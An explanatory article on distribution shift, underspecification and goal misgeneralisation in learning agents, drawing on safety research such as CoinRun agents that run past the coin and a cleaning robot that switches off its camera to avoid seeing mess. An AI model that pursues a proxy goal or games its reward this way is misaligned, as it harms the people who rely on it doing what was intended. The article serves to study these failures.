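# Unintended behaviour of learning agents after a change of environment

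## Learning agents, changing environments and what training leaves undetermined

A learning agent is a system that chooses actions and whose behaviour is shaped at least partly by a procedure that adjusts it in response to data. Game-playing programs, traffic-light controllers and language models that operate software can all be learning agents. Such a system can do what its designers want while conditions resemble those in which it learned, then do something nobody intended once conditions change. The cause often exists before the change, because training data usually leave part of an agent's behaviour undetermined and the procedure corrects only the errors that the data reveal.

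### The parts of a learning agent

An agent's environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and observes the result. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning most concerned with agents, it also receives a reward, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a single number indicating how well the agent is performing. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed, and the goal of training is to find a policy that maximises reward over time. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples that come with the correct answer. Most of what follows applies to both kinds of learning.

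In a modern agent, the policy depends on parameters, which are adjustable numbers such as the weights of a neural network. The agent's hypothesis space is the set of all policies it could represent under any setting of its parameters. The update rule changes the parameters as data arrive. The most common update rule is gradient descent, which computes how the error would change if each parameter rose slightly, then shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

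Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) formalised this picture in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They treat an agent as a function from its full history of actions and observations to probabilities for its next action. A learning rule selects, after each history, one member of a collection of simpler agents, so learning is a search through that collection. For a neural network, each member is one assignment of weights. They prove that any agent can be described this way, and add that every agent either stops searching at some point, in at least some of its possible histories, or searches forever.

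### How an environment can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained in and those it encounters later. Situations that were absent or very rare in training are out of distribution. Different kinds of shift affect an agent in different ways.

Sometimes only the inputs change. In the notation of *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), the probability p(x) of meeting an input x becomes q(x), while the relation p(y | x) between x and the correct output y stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. It happens, for example, when a speech recogniser that learned from clean recordings has to work in a noisy street. The correct transcription of the words is the same, but the sound is unfamiliar. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) reports that such systems perform very poorly on noisy speech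 and are often highly confident in their mistakes.

In concept shift, the relation between input and correct output changes, so a familiar input now requires a different output. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) illustrates this with a traffic signal controller that counts the vehicles in each lane. If traffic patterns in the city change, the same count can be followed by very different traffic at the junction over the next few minutes, and the green phase that used to clear the queue no longer does.

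The dynamics, meaning how the environment responds to the agent's actions, can also change. As a factory robot's joints wear, a motor command that used to bring the arm to the right spot stops short of it. One can regard this as concept shift, with the state and action as input and the next state as output, but it deserves its own name because each misplaced movement changes the situation in which the agent must act next.

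Finally, the reward can change. A delivery firm might switch from scoring its dispatching program on speed to scoring it on fuel use. The roads and vans stay the same, but a program that keeps doing exactly what it learned now does the wrong thing. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "task generalisation" when only the reward differs between training and testing, and "dynamics generalisation" when only the dynamics differ. Studies of changing environments mostly vary the reward, the dynamics or both. Changes in what the agent can observe, or in the actions open to it, are less explored, according to the review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

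Real shifts are seldom easy to classify. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* tracked a system that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, around each health system's first COVID-19 case. Between three weeks before that case and three weeks after it, the number of hospital patients fell by 35%, yet daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The inputs had clearly changed. The relation between symptoms and sepsis may have changed as well, since a new infection can produce some of the same signs. These figures don't show how many of the extra alerts were false, because the patients who remained may well have been sicker.

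### Agents that have stopped learning and agents that have not

What a shift does to an agent depends on whether the agent is still learning when it comes.

Most agents built by reinforcement learning do not keep learning after they are deployed. Their developers train them and then freeze their parameters, which *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls "train-then-fix". AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, worked this way, and so have controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. Once the parameters are fixed, only the environment can change. The agent's response to every possible situation, including those it has never met, is settled when training ends, and a change of environment only reveals some of those responses.

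Other agents keep updating while in use. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day, learns from whether they accept its suggestions, in cycles of one and a half to two hours. Since 2021, Lyft has used a program that matches drivers with riders and revises its estimates from the results of its own matches. The parameters of such agents may have changed before a shift in the environment, during months when performance looked steady, or may change because of the shift, as the agent updates on unfamiliar data.

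An agent's own actions can also change its environment. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) let an agent learn continuously in a small simulated world. It earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first the agent was so unskilled that any improvement in its chopping increased its reward. Once it was skilled, it usually cleared the whole forest, then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to chop sustainably. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently.

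The distinction between fixed and updating agents is not perfectly sharp. A learner becomes a fixed agent if its update steps shrink to zero, and a firm that retrains its model every few months runs a series of fixed agents. A language model can change its behaviour in response to the text in its context, even though its weights do not change.

Researchers disagree about whether it is safer to freeze a policy or let it keep learning. The case for freezing is that engineers can test a fixed policy at length and catalogue its failures before anyone relies on it. Behdin and colleagues answer that the environment changes anyway, so a fixed policy either degrades or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. In their simulation of a pendulum with a gradually rusting joint, the fixed policy failed as friction increased, while the agent that kept learning maintained its performance. This is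 good evidence that fixed policies degrade, but weaker evidence that updating policies stay safe, because feedback such as an accepted suggestion corrects only what it measures. Lyft's engineers remarked that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and ran extensive live comparisons between policies before the global launch.

### A model with two weights

A small example illustrates most of the problem. Suppose an agent steers a car using two numbers, where x1 is how sharply its own lane bends and x2 is how sharply the car ahead is turning. The correct steering command is y = x1. The agent computes its command as w1·x1 + w2·x2, and training has to set the two weights.

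During training the car ahead always follows the same lane, so x2 = x1 in every example. The agent's output is then (w1 + w2)·x1, which is correct whenever w1 + w2 = 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy that condition, and no amount of further data of the same kind can distinguish between them.

Then the car comes to a fork, and the car ahead takes the other branch. Now x2 = −x1, so the output becomes (w1 − w2)·x1.

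| Weights (w1, w2) | Error in training | Output after the shift | Behaviour at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | x1 | keeps to its own lane |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | drives straight on, between the branches |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −x1 | follows the other car |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 3·x1 | turns three times too sharply |

For weights that fit the training data perfectly, the squared error after the shift is 4·w2²·x1². This error has no upper limit, because w2 can be arbitrarily large if w1 compensates. This is only a covariate shift, because it changes which pairs of inputs occur but not the correct command, which is x1 both before the fork and at it.

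A standard correction for covariate shift weights each training example by its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old. Amodei and colleagues point out that the resulting estimates can have very large or even infinite variance unless the two distributions are close. The method cannot help here, because the training set contains no example with x2 = −x1 apart from straight road, where both inputs are zero. If the two inputs had differed in even one training example, (1, 0) would have been the only pair without error.

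An undetermined direction is a change in parameters that doesn't affect performance on the current data. In the model, this means raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount. Researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well in training but behave differently elsewhere.

Gradient descent does not move the weights in this direction. The squared error in training is (w1 + w2 − 1)²·x1², and its slope is the same for both weights, 2(w1 + w2 − 1)·x1², so every update adds the same amount to w1 as to w2. With suitably small steps, the sum moves towards 1, while the difference w1 − w2, which determines the output at the fork, keeps its starting value. An agent that begins at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), and one that begins at (−0.5, 0.5) ends at (0, 1). Shah and colleagues state that in deep learning generally, which of two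 equally good settings training returns depends on random effects, such as the initial parameters, and on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well.

So far the agent has stopped learning before it reaches the fork. Suppose instead that it continues to update, and that something unrelated to steering, perhaps rounding in the arithmetic or a side effect of training on another task, lowers w1 and raises w2 by 0.001 at every step. An agent that starts at the ideal (1, 0) reaches (0.5, 0.5) after 500 steps and (0, 1) after 1,000. Its error on the current data stays at zero, so the update rule makes no correction. A gradual change in parameters or behaviour that the current data do not correct is called drift. If the sign of the change were random at each step, the changes would partly cancel, and covering the same distance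 would typically take about a million steps. If a change raised both weights together, it would cause an error at once and gradient descent would reverse it.

Continued learning can also fix the problem. If the agent receives the correct command as feedback at the fork, the error becomes (w1 − w2 − 1)²·x1². Gradient descent then changes the difference w1 − w2 but not the sum w1 + w2, and again with small enough steps, it reaches (1, 0) from any of the weights in the table. But the agent needs that feedback and time to learn from it, and if it starts at (0, 1), its first command is still a full turn the wrong way.

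### A concern of AI safety, and how it differs from a wrong reward

Statisticians had studied distribution shift long before anyone connected it with AI safety. Amodei and colleagues listed it among five practical research problems about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. They considered a model that is trained under one distribution, p0, and used under another, p*. They wanted the model to perform well often under p*. They also wanted it to detect when it was performing badly, because they were particularly worried about silent errors. Their running example is a cleaning robot trained on factory floors that uses the same harsh chemicals in an office, or washes a pet with soap because it has never encountered one before.

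The same list includes a problem that is easy to confuse with this one, a wrongly written reward. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own camera. This can happen without any change in the environment, and better training does not fix it, because a wrong objective leads to harm, in their words, "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". In the steering model, if the designer mistakenly rewards the command 2·x1, training drives w1 + w2 to 2, and the car turns twice as sharply as it should, even on the roads where it learned. More data only brings the sum closer to 2.

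*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses this division to sort a set of simple test environments. Each environment has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers want. Failures are robustness problems if the agent's reward matches this function and specification problems if it doesn't. Distribution shift is classed as a robustness problem.

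That test works because someone has written down the hidden function for every situation, including those that never arise in training. People rarely do this outside a toy world. In the steering example, a designer who wanted the car to follow its lane and one who wanted it to follow the car ahead would have supplied identical training data. Whether the behaviour at the fork counts as a mistake depends on the designer's intention, which the training data did not contain. The two faults can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that designers can specify a goal imperfectly and that the system can also generalise in an undesirable way once it is in use. Correcting the reward would fix only the first fault. An agent trained from scratch on the corrected reward could still show goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal out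 of distribution after training on a correct reward.

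## Why equal performance in training does not fix behaviour elsewhere

Developers usually judge a trained model on held-out data, which are examples from the same source as the training data that they set aside before training. A good score is evidence that the model has done more than memorise its training examples. But held-out data have the same gaps as training data. In the steering example, the car ahead would keep to the lane in both sets, so testing on either one could not reveal whether the model follows the lane or the car.

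D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how much this matters in practice. They treat underspecification as a property of the whole training pipeline, including the data, the model design, the training procedure and the held-out test. Let F* be the set of models in the hypothesis space whose held-out error is about as low as the pipeline can achieve. In an underspecified pipeline, F* has many members, and if the pipeline distinguishes between models only by held-out error, it returns an arbitrary one. Even if F* contains a model that would work after the shift, the pipeline may return a different one.

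### How underspecification differs from a mismatch

Other failures after deployment are structural, meaning that what works best in training conflicts with what works in use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied strongly on the surgical ink doctors often use to mark the skin around lesions they judge to be cancerous. The ink reflects the doctor's judgement, which may rest on information that the photograph doesn't contain, so the most accurate model on those photographs has to use the ink. That model will do worse in a clinic where it sees lesions before anyone has marked them.

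An underspecified pipeline involves no such conflict. Some models in F* rely on a shortcut and others don't, but all do equally well on held-out data. Training the same pipeline several times can distinguish the two situations. A structural failure should appear in every copy to about the same degree, whereas copies from an underspecified pipeline should differ after the shift. Correcting the structural failure by preventing the model from using the ink lowers accuracy on the original photographs, but correcting underspecification by choosing a better member of F* need not.

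### An epidemic that early data cannot forecast

Underspecification can spoil a forecast even when the model has exactly the right form and the process behind the data never changes. D'Amour and colleagues show this with the SIR model of epidemics, which divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). With an infection rate β and a recovery rate γ, the numbers change as follows:

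dS/dt = −β·S·I/N

dI/dt = β·S·I/N − γ·I

dR/dt = γ·I

Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − γ, the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Early case counts therefore determine little beyond this difference, and raising both rates by the same amount would barely change the counts.

The final toll depends on their ratio instead. Dividing the first equation by the third gives dS/dR = −(β/γ)·S/N, which means that S falls exponentially as R rises. When the epidemic is over nobody is infected, and the share z of people who have caught the disease satisfies z = 1 − exp(−(β/γ)·z). Three pairs of rates with the same early growth give very different epidemics:

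| Infection rate β | Recovery rate γ | Early growth per day | Average days infectious | Share infected at the peak | Share infected in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 30% | 94% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 6% | 58% |
| 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4% | 18% |

In every row, cases at first double about every three and a half days. Once 1% of the population has caught the disease, growth is 0.197 a day for the rates 0.3 and 0.1, and 0.194 a day for 0.6 and 0.4. Ordinary noise in case counts would hide that difference. The curves separate only later, as fewer susceptible people remain. When 10% have caught the disease, growth is 0.17 a day for the first pair of rates and 0.14 for the second.

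D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early infections by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the starting value they chose for the infectious period. Two fits that matched the observations equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. More counts from the same early weeks would hardly help. But if doctors measure how long patients remain infectious, they can determine γ, and β can then be calculated from the growth rate. Epidemiologists whose models inform policy use such outside data.

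### The same pipeline with different random seeds

For large neural networks, nobody can write down F* in this way. D'Amour and colleagues sampled it by training the same pipeline repeatedly, changing little more than the random seed, which affects arbitrary details such as the initial weights. They first checked that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out performance, then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. A stress test may score subgroups separately, use data that differ from the training data in a known way, or alter one feature of an input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

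The main results come from systems of 2020. ResNet-50 and BiT are image classifiers, and BiT is larger and was trained on far more data. BERT is a language model, and the version used had 340 million parameters.

| Task and model | Copies trained | Held-out performance | Stress test | Result of the stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated images | 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
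| Naming objects, BiT | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Strongly altered contrast | 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| Scoring how similar two sentences are, BERT | 100 | Correlation with human scores 0.87 to 0.90 | Reliance on gender stereotypes | Correlation with women's share of each occupation 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to, BERT | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Reliance on gender stereotypes | Correlation with women's share of each occupation 0.26 to 0.51 |

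In both image experiments, the spread between copies was roughly twenty times as large under the stress test as on ordinary images. Held-out accuracy didn't predict which copies would perform best on corrupted images, as no correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero. For many occupations, the language test compared how similar a model rated "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with how similar it rated "a man is walking" and the same doctor sentence. The difference between the two scores closely followed the real proportion of women in each job in some copies and only weakly in others, and this had little relation to the copies' accuracy. A model could therefore do the task well without the stereotype, but the training pipeline didn't prevent models from learning it.

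The medical evidence is more uneven. The researchers trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on a type of camera absent from training. Accuracy varied more between copies on that camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images did not explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two copies had predicted probabilities that were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras but differed in calibration on the fifth. The evidence was weaker for a system that classifies skin conditions. Accuracy varied between its copies for some skin types, but chance could account for the variation in one of the two most variable groups (p = 0.29), and the evidence for the other was modest (p = 0.03).

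The health-record experiment used data on 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Fifteen models, trained with five random seeds for each of three network designs, scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a standard measure of precision and recall. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The models' scores fell and varied more. Two models that differed only in their seed each reversed many decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary check, a model trained without the time of day did equally well on the original held-out data, so the designers could have removed the dependence on it.

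The effect occurs in linear models as well as neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that one can stand in for another, and each model used a different selection. The models performed almost equally well on British participants in a health database, but their ranking on that group only weakly predicted their ranking on the other participants, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

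These numbers also limit how much underspecification can explain. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50 models' accuracy by 56 points on average, while the copies differed from one another by only a few points. The researchers stress that changing the seed explores a small part of F*, so the full range of differences is probably wider. But a drop common to all copies may have a common cause, such as a preference built into the network's design, and averaging over seeds would not reveal it.

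Later work supports both readings. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to estimate how far its answers can be trusted. Results varied more between seeds as the test data moved further from the training data, but the overall pattern of decline was the same across seeds. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations that add the variance between seeds to the usual statistical uncertainty, which raises the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another. If two copies of one model can differ significantly, the result of a single comparison between two different models may be due to chance.

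### What a bound on the error can guarantee

Seed experiments sample what can go wrong. A theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, limits it, at least for models that answer yes or no. They call the training conditions the source and the new conditions the target. For every hypothesis h in the hypothesis space H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d + λ

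where ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the probabilities that h answers wrongly in the source and in the target. Their full statement adds a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

The last term, λ, is the smallest total error across both domains that any hypothesis in H achieves. If λ is large, no hypothesis in H does well in both domains, and training on source data alone cannot reliably produce a good model for the target. A severe concept shift makes λ large. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if the correct rule is the same in both domains and H contains it.

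The probability that two hypotheses in H give different answers can differ between the source and the target. The divergence d is twice the largest such difference over all pairs in H.

For the proof, let h* be the hypothesis with the smallest total error. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target. That rate is at most ½·d higher than their rate of disagreement in the source, which is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these three inequalities gives the bound.

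Now suppose the shift falls on an undetermined direction. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of photographs in which cars appear in cities and birds in nature. One rule identifies the object by its shape and another by its background. The two rules agree on every training photograph, but they disagree on every target photograph if the target consists of birds in streets and cars in fields. Their rate of disagreement rises from 0 to 1, the largest possible change, so d is 2 and ½·d is 1. Even with no error in training and λ equal to zero, the theorem guarantees only that the target error is at most 100%, which is true of any model.

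One rule is always right in the target and the other is always wrong, but both receive the same bound because d depends on the whole hypothesis space, not on which rule training returned. The bound is more useful when the old pattern rarely breaks. If one new photograph in ten broke it, this pair of rules would contribute only 0.1. But a large network can represent many rules, and the pair with the largest gap determines d.

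Developers can estimate d without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The easier they are to tell apart, the larger the divergence. The estimate could warn developers once the new conditions have arrived, but it would not show which models are at risk. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes the term λ as impossible to estimate, and *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) notes that it often makes the bound very loose. Developers also cannot safely shrink d alone, for instance by training a network to extract features that look alike in both domains. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out that such methods also change λ, which may rise while d falls.

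### Counting the distinct solutions

If the danger comes from having many solutions, it would help to know how many there are. Teney and colleagues define the degree of underspecification as the fraction of the hypothesis space, by volume, occupied by the largest set of models that all have low training and held-out error but give different answers on almost every out-of-distribution input.

The definition, taken literally, is too strict for questions with two possible answers, because at least two of any three models must agree on any given input, so no more than two models could satisfy the last condition. In practice, Teney and colleagues use a looser test. They train several models together and penalise them when small changes to an input affect their outputs in similar ways, which pushes the models to rely on different features. A second penalty discourages sensitivity to changes that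 never occur in natural data, such as altering isolated pixels. The number of models that can keep both penalties low and still fit the data is a rough measure of underspecification, although they left a thorough check of that measure to later work.

They tried this on images made of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, every tile indicated the same label, so a model could predict it from any one of them. Ordinary training produced a model that used only a few pixels of the handwritten digit. It was right 99.8% of the time when only that tile indicated the label, and did about as well as chance when only one of the others did. With both penalties, four models were enough to find a good one for each tile. After further training and combination, the best versions averaged 85.4% over the four tests, compared with 85.5% for models trained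 directly on the test conditions.

On a real dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, a classifier trained in the usual way was 68.4% accurate at hospitals not included in training. The best of twelve models trained with the penalties, again after further training and combination, reached 82.5%. The classifier and the twelve models all used the same fixed features, so the information needed for the better result was already available to the classifier, which did not use it.

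But Teney and colleagues selected the best models using labelled images from the new hospitals. Their result shows that better models existed, but not how developers could have recognised them in advance. Accuracy at the original hospitals did not identify them. When the researchers set aside 1% of the new images, fewer than 1,000, accuracy on that sample correlated almost perfectly (99.87%) with accuracy on the rest. A small amount of data from the new conditions can thus be more useful for choosing a model than a large amount from the old ones. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) belongs to a line of work that keeps several hypotheses open until such data is available.

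Researchers disagree about how well held-out accuracy predicts performance in new conditions. Teney and colleagues argue that developers cannot rely on it to choose a model for such conditions without further assumptions, though they acknowledge that others have suggested the opposite. The earlier image experiments gave mixed results. BiT copies with higher standard accuracy also tended to do better on photographs of objects in unusual settings and positions, with a rank correlation of 0.47. For ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.22 and could have been due to chance. Held-out accuracy may therefore be informative for some shifts, but developers would have to know in advance which ones.

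### When the designers' own intention is undefined

All these examples still have a correct answer after the shift. A pathologist can say whether the new tissue contains a tumour, and the epidemic eventually infects a definite number of people. The problem is harder when the concepts the designers used to state their goal no longer fit the world as the agent understands it.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose ontology, meaning the set of states and objects in its model of the world, can be replaced. Its utility function, which gives each outcome a value, refers to the old ontology. Suppose the goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and the designers specified it through the movement of atoms as classical physics describes them. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined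 objects, the goal has no obvious meaning. de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the agent has to resolve it before it can plan.

One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designers care about effects in the world, and sensory signals are only a proxy for those. He instead proposes translating the utility function from the old model to the new one. If U is the utility function on the old states, and φ maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states, then the value of a new state is the average of U over that distribution.

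To find φ, he uses a second map that runs from old states to new ones. He translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back. This should give nearly the same prediction as the new model. The same must hold in the other direction, and the models should also agree about what the agent will observe. A search program adjusts both maps to minimise the total discrepancy.

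de Blanc tested the idea on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five. The program matched the ends with the ends and split the middle position almost equally between the old second and third positions. The translated goal was still to stand at the right end, as intuition suggests. But this goal was an easy one to translate. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same map would give full value to the second of the five positions and about half to the middle one. Neither model of the corridor contains anything that could show whether the designers would accept that. de Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc, and it is not computationally feasible for large ontologies.

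In *Generalised models*, a sequence of posts, Stuart Armstrong studies a broader problem that can arise when moving from one imperfect model to another, which he calls "model splintering". *Technical model refinement formalism* represents a model by a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. When a finer model replaces a coarse one, one old description may cover several new ones. For example, a litre of ideal gas at a given temperature and pressure could be a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen, which a finer theory treats differently. A rule written for the coarse description then doesn't determine what to do in each finer case.

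An input can fall outside the training distribution while the concept being learned stays clear. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs is out of distribution when it meets a white cat, but anyone can supply the label. Moral and political concepts can be less robust, and may become unclear even without an ordinary distribution shift. In the talk *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences are strong but underdefined. While Yugoslavia held together, that person could be loyal to both Croatia and Yugoslavia without ranking them. After the country broke up, the two loyalties could conflict. An agent trained on the person's choices from the 1980s would have no data about which should take priority, and the person might not have known either. Labels collected after the breakup would partly record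 a new decision, so they could not show that the agent had misunderstood an earlier one.

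## Goal misgeneralisation: skills carry over and the goal does not

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, from a capability failure, in which it stops doing anything sensible. Both can happen in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues produced a capability failure by changing the contrast of the images the agent received. When they moved the coin instead, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

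Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes a similar distinction between benign failures, which are ordinary mistakes, and malign ones, in which a system works competently towards something its designers would reject. Langosco and colleagues think competent failures may be more dangerous, because an agent that keeps its skills can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable agent causes only accidents. Those accidents can be serious, for instance if the agent is driving a car, but an incapable agent doesn't work around obstacles to reach a harmful outcome.

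### The definition

Langosco and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and still behaves as if it were pursuing some goal. Low reward is easy to measure. To measure goal pursuit, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces.

On one explanation, the policy is an "agent" in a narrow sense, meaning that it chooses its actions to maximise some reward R. On the other, it is a "device", a policy d that responds to what it observes without being optimised for anything. Since nobody knows in advance which R or which d is at work, the method averages over all of them:

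p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

Here η_agt(R) is the plausibility of the reward R before anyone has watched the policy act, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the trajectory τ. Summing their product over every possible R gives p_agt(τ), the probability of the trajectory if the policy is an agent. The second line defines p_dev(τ) in the same way for devices. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if, in the new environment, its reward is low and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ) for the trajectories it produces.

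Running a device gives the probability of a trajectory under that device. Calculating this probability for an agent requires an assumption about how reliably it pursues its goals. A common choice is to make p_agt(τ | R), the probability of trajectory τ given reward function R, proportional to exp(R(τ)), so each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20 by 20 grid. The possible goals were the accessible squares, all equally plausible, and the true goal, which could move. The devices could observe only the type of square ahead of them. In the table, lower numbers in the middle columns mean better explanations.

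| Trajectory | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | Probability that it came from an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The measure separated the incapable policy from the other three. But the experimenters had scripted these trajectories instead of training agents to produce them, so the cases were unusually clear. They acknowledge that it is generally hard to choose a useful prior over goals and that the computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. In their video-game experiments, they therefore watched the agents and proposed a goal that fitted the behaviour, without calculating these probabilities.

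### Two necessary conditions

Goal misgeneralisation requires training that is diverse enough to produce robust skills. An agent that practises on a single level can memorise a sequence of button presses that is useless on other levels. Goal misgeneralisation also requires a proxy, a different reward R′ that correlates with the intended reward in training but not after the shift. Without a proxy, an agent that did well in training and kept its skills would continue to do well.

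These conditions are easily met. Langosco and colleagues note that almost every real problem needs diverse training and that complex environments are full of proxies. The conditions don't guarantee a failure, though, because an agent may learn the intended goal even when a proxy is available. The outcome depends mostly on the agent's inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect a proxy to be easier to learn if it relies on simpler features or yields reward more often. They compare this to human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. They also cite earlier work in which learners with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when they trained on a proxy. A proxy can therefore help a learner as long as the environment stays the same.

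### Coins, cheese and keys

The video-game experiments used altered versions of Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with program-generated levels. Agents received only the pixels on the screen and normally trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. In CoinRun, agents earn points only by touching the coin, which gives 10 points and ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

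The agent learned to handle new obstacles because the training levels varied, but it could not learn the difference between "reach the coin" and "go right" because the coin's position never changed. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it much more reliably, and more randomisation improved the result further.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten random seeds. Their agents scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that they picked up misplaced coins only by running into them. The original agents seem to have differed slightly, since they missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. In the repeat experiment, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the training levels was enough to produce agents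 that could find coins anywhere.

In a second game, the agent was a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner in training, and when Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position a little in training helped less than similar variety did in CoinRun. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large.

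This result goes beyond underspecification in the strict sense, because the training data did distinguish the two goals. Once the cheese moved around, heading for the cheese earned more discounted reward than heading for the corner. The difference may have been too small to change the agent's behaviour. Training discounted later reward by 0.1% per step, so an agent that wasted ten steps on its way to nearby cheese would have lost only about 1% of its reward. In CoinRun, an agent that ran past a misplaced coin could lose all 10 points. If this explanation is right, a few training examples in which the proxy fails completely can be more useful than many in which it is slightly inefficient.

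In the third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay lowered the discounted value of its reward. Collecting keys had also been an imperfect proxy for opening chests in training, but keys provided more frequent milestones than chests.

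### One agent, two proxies

The agents in these experiments had a learned actor, which chose actions, and a learned critic, which estimated how much reward would follow from the current state. The actor learned from the critic's estimates, so one might expect both to acquire the same goal.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character was just in front of the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right.

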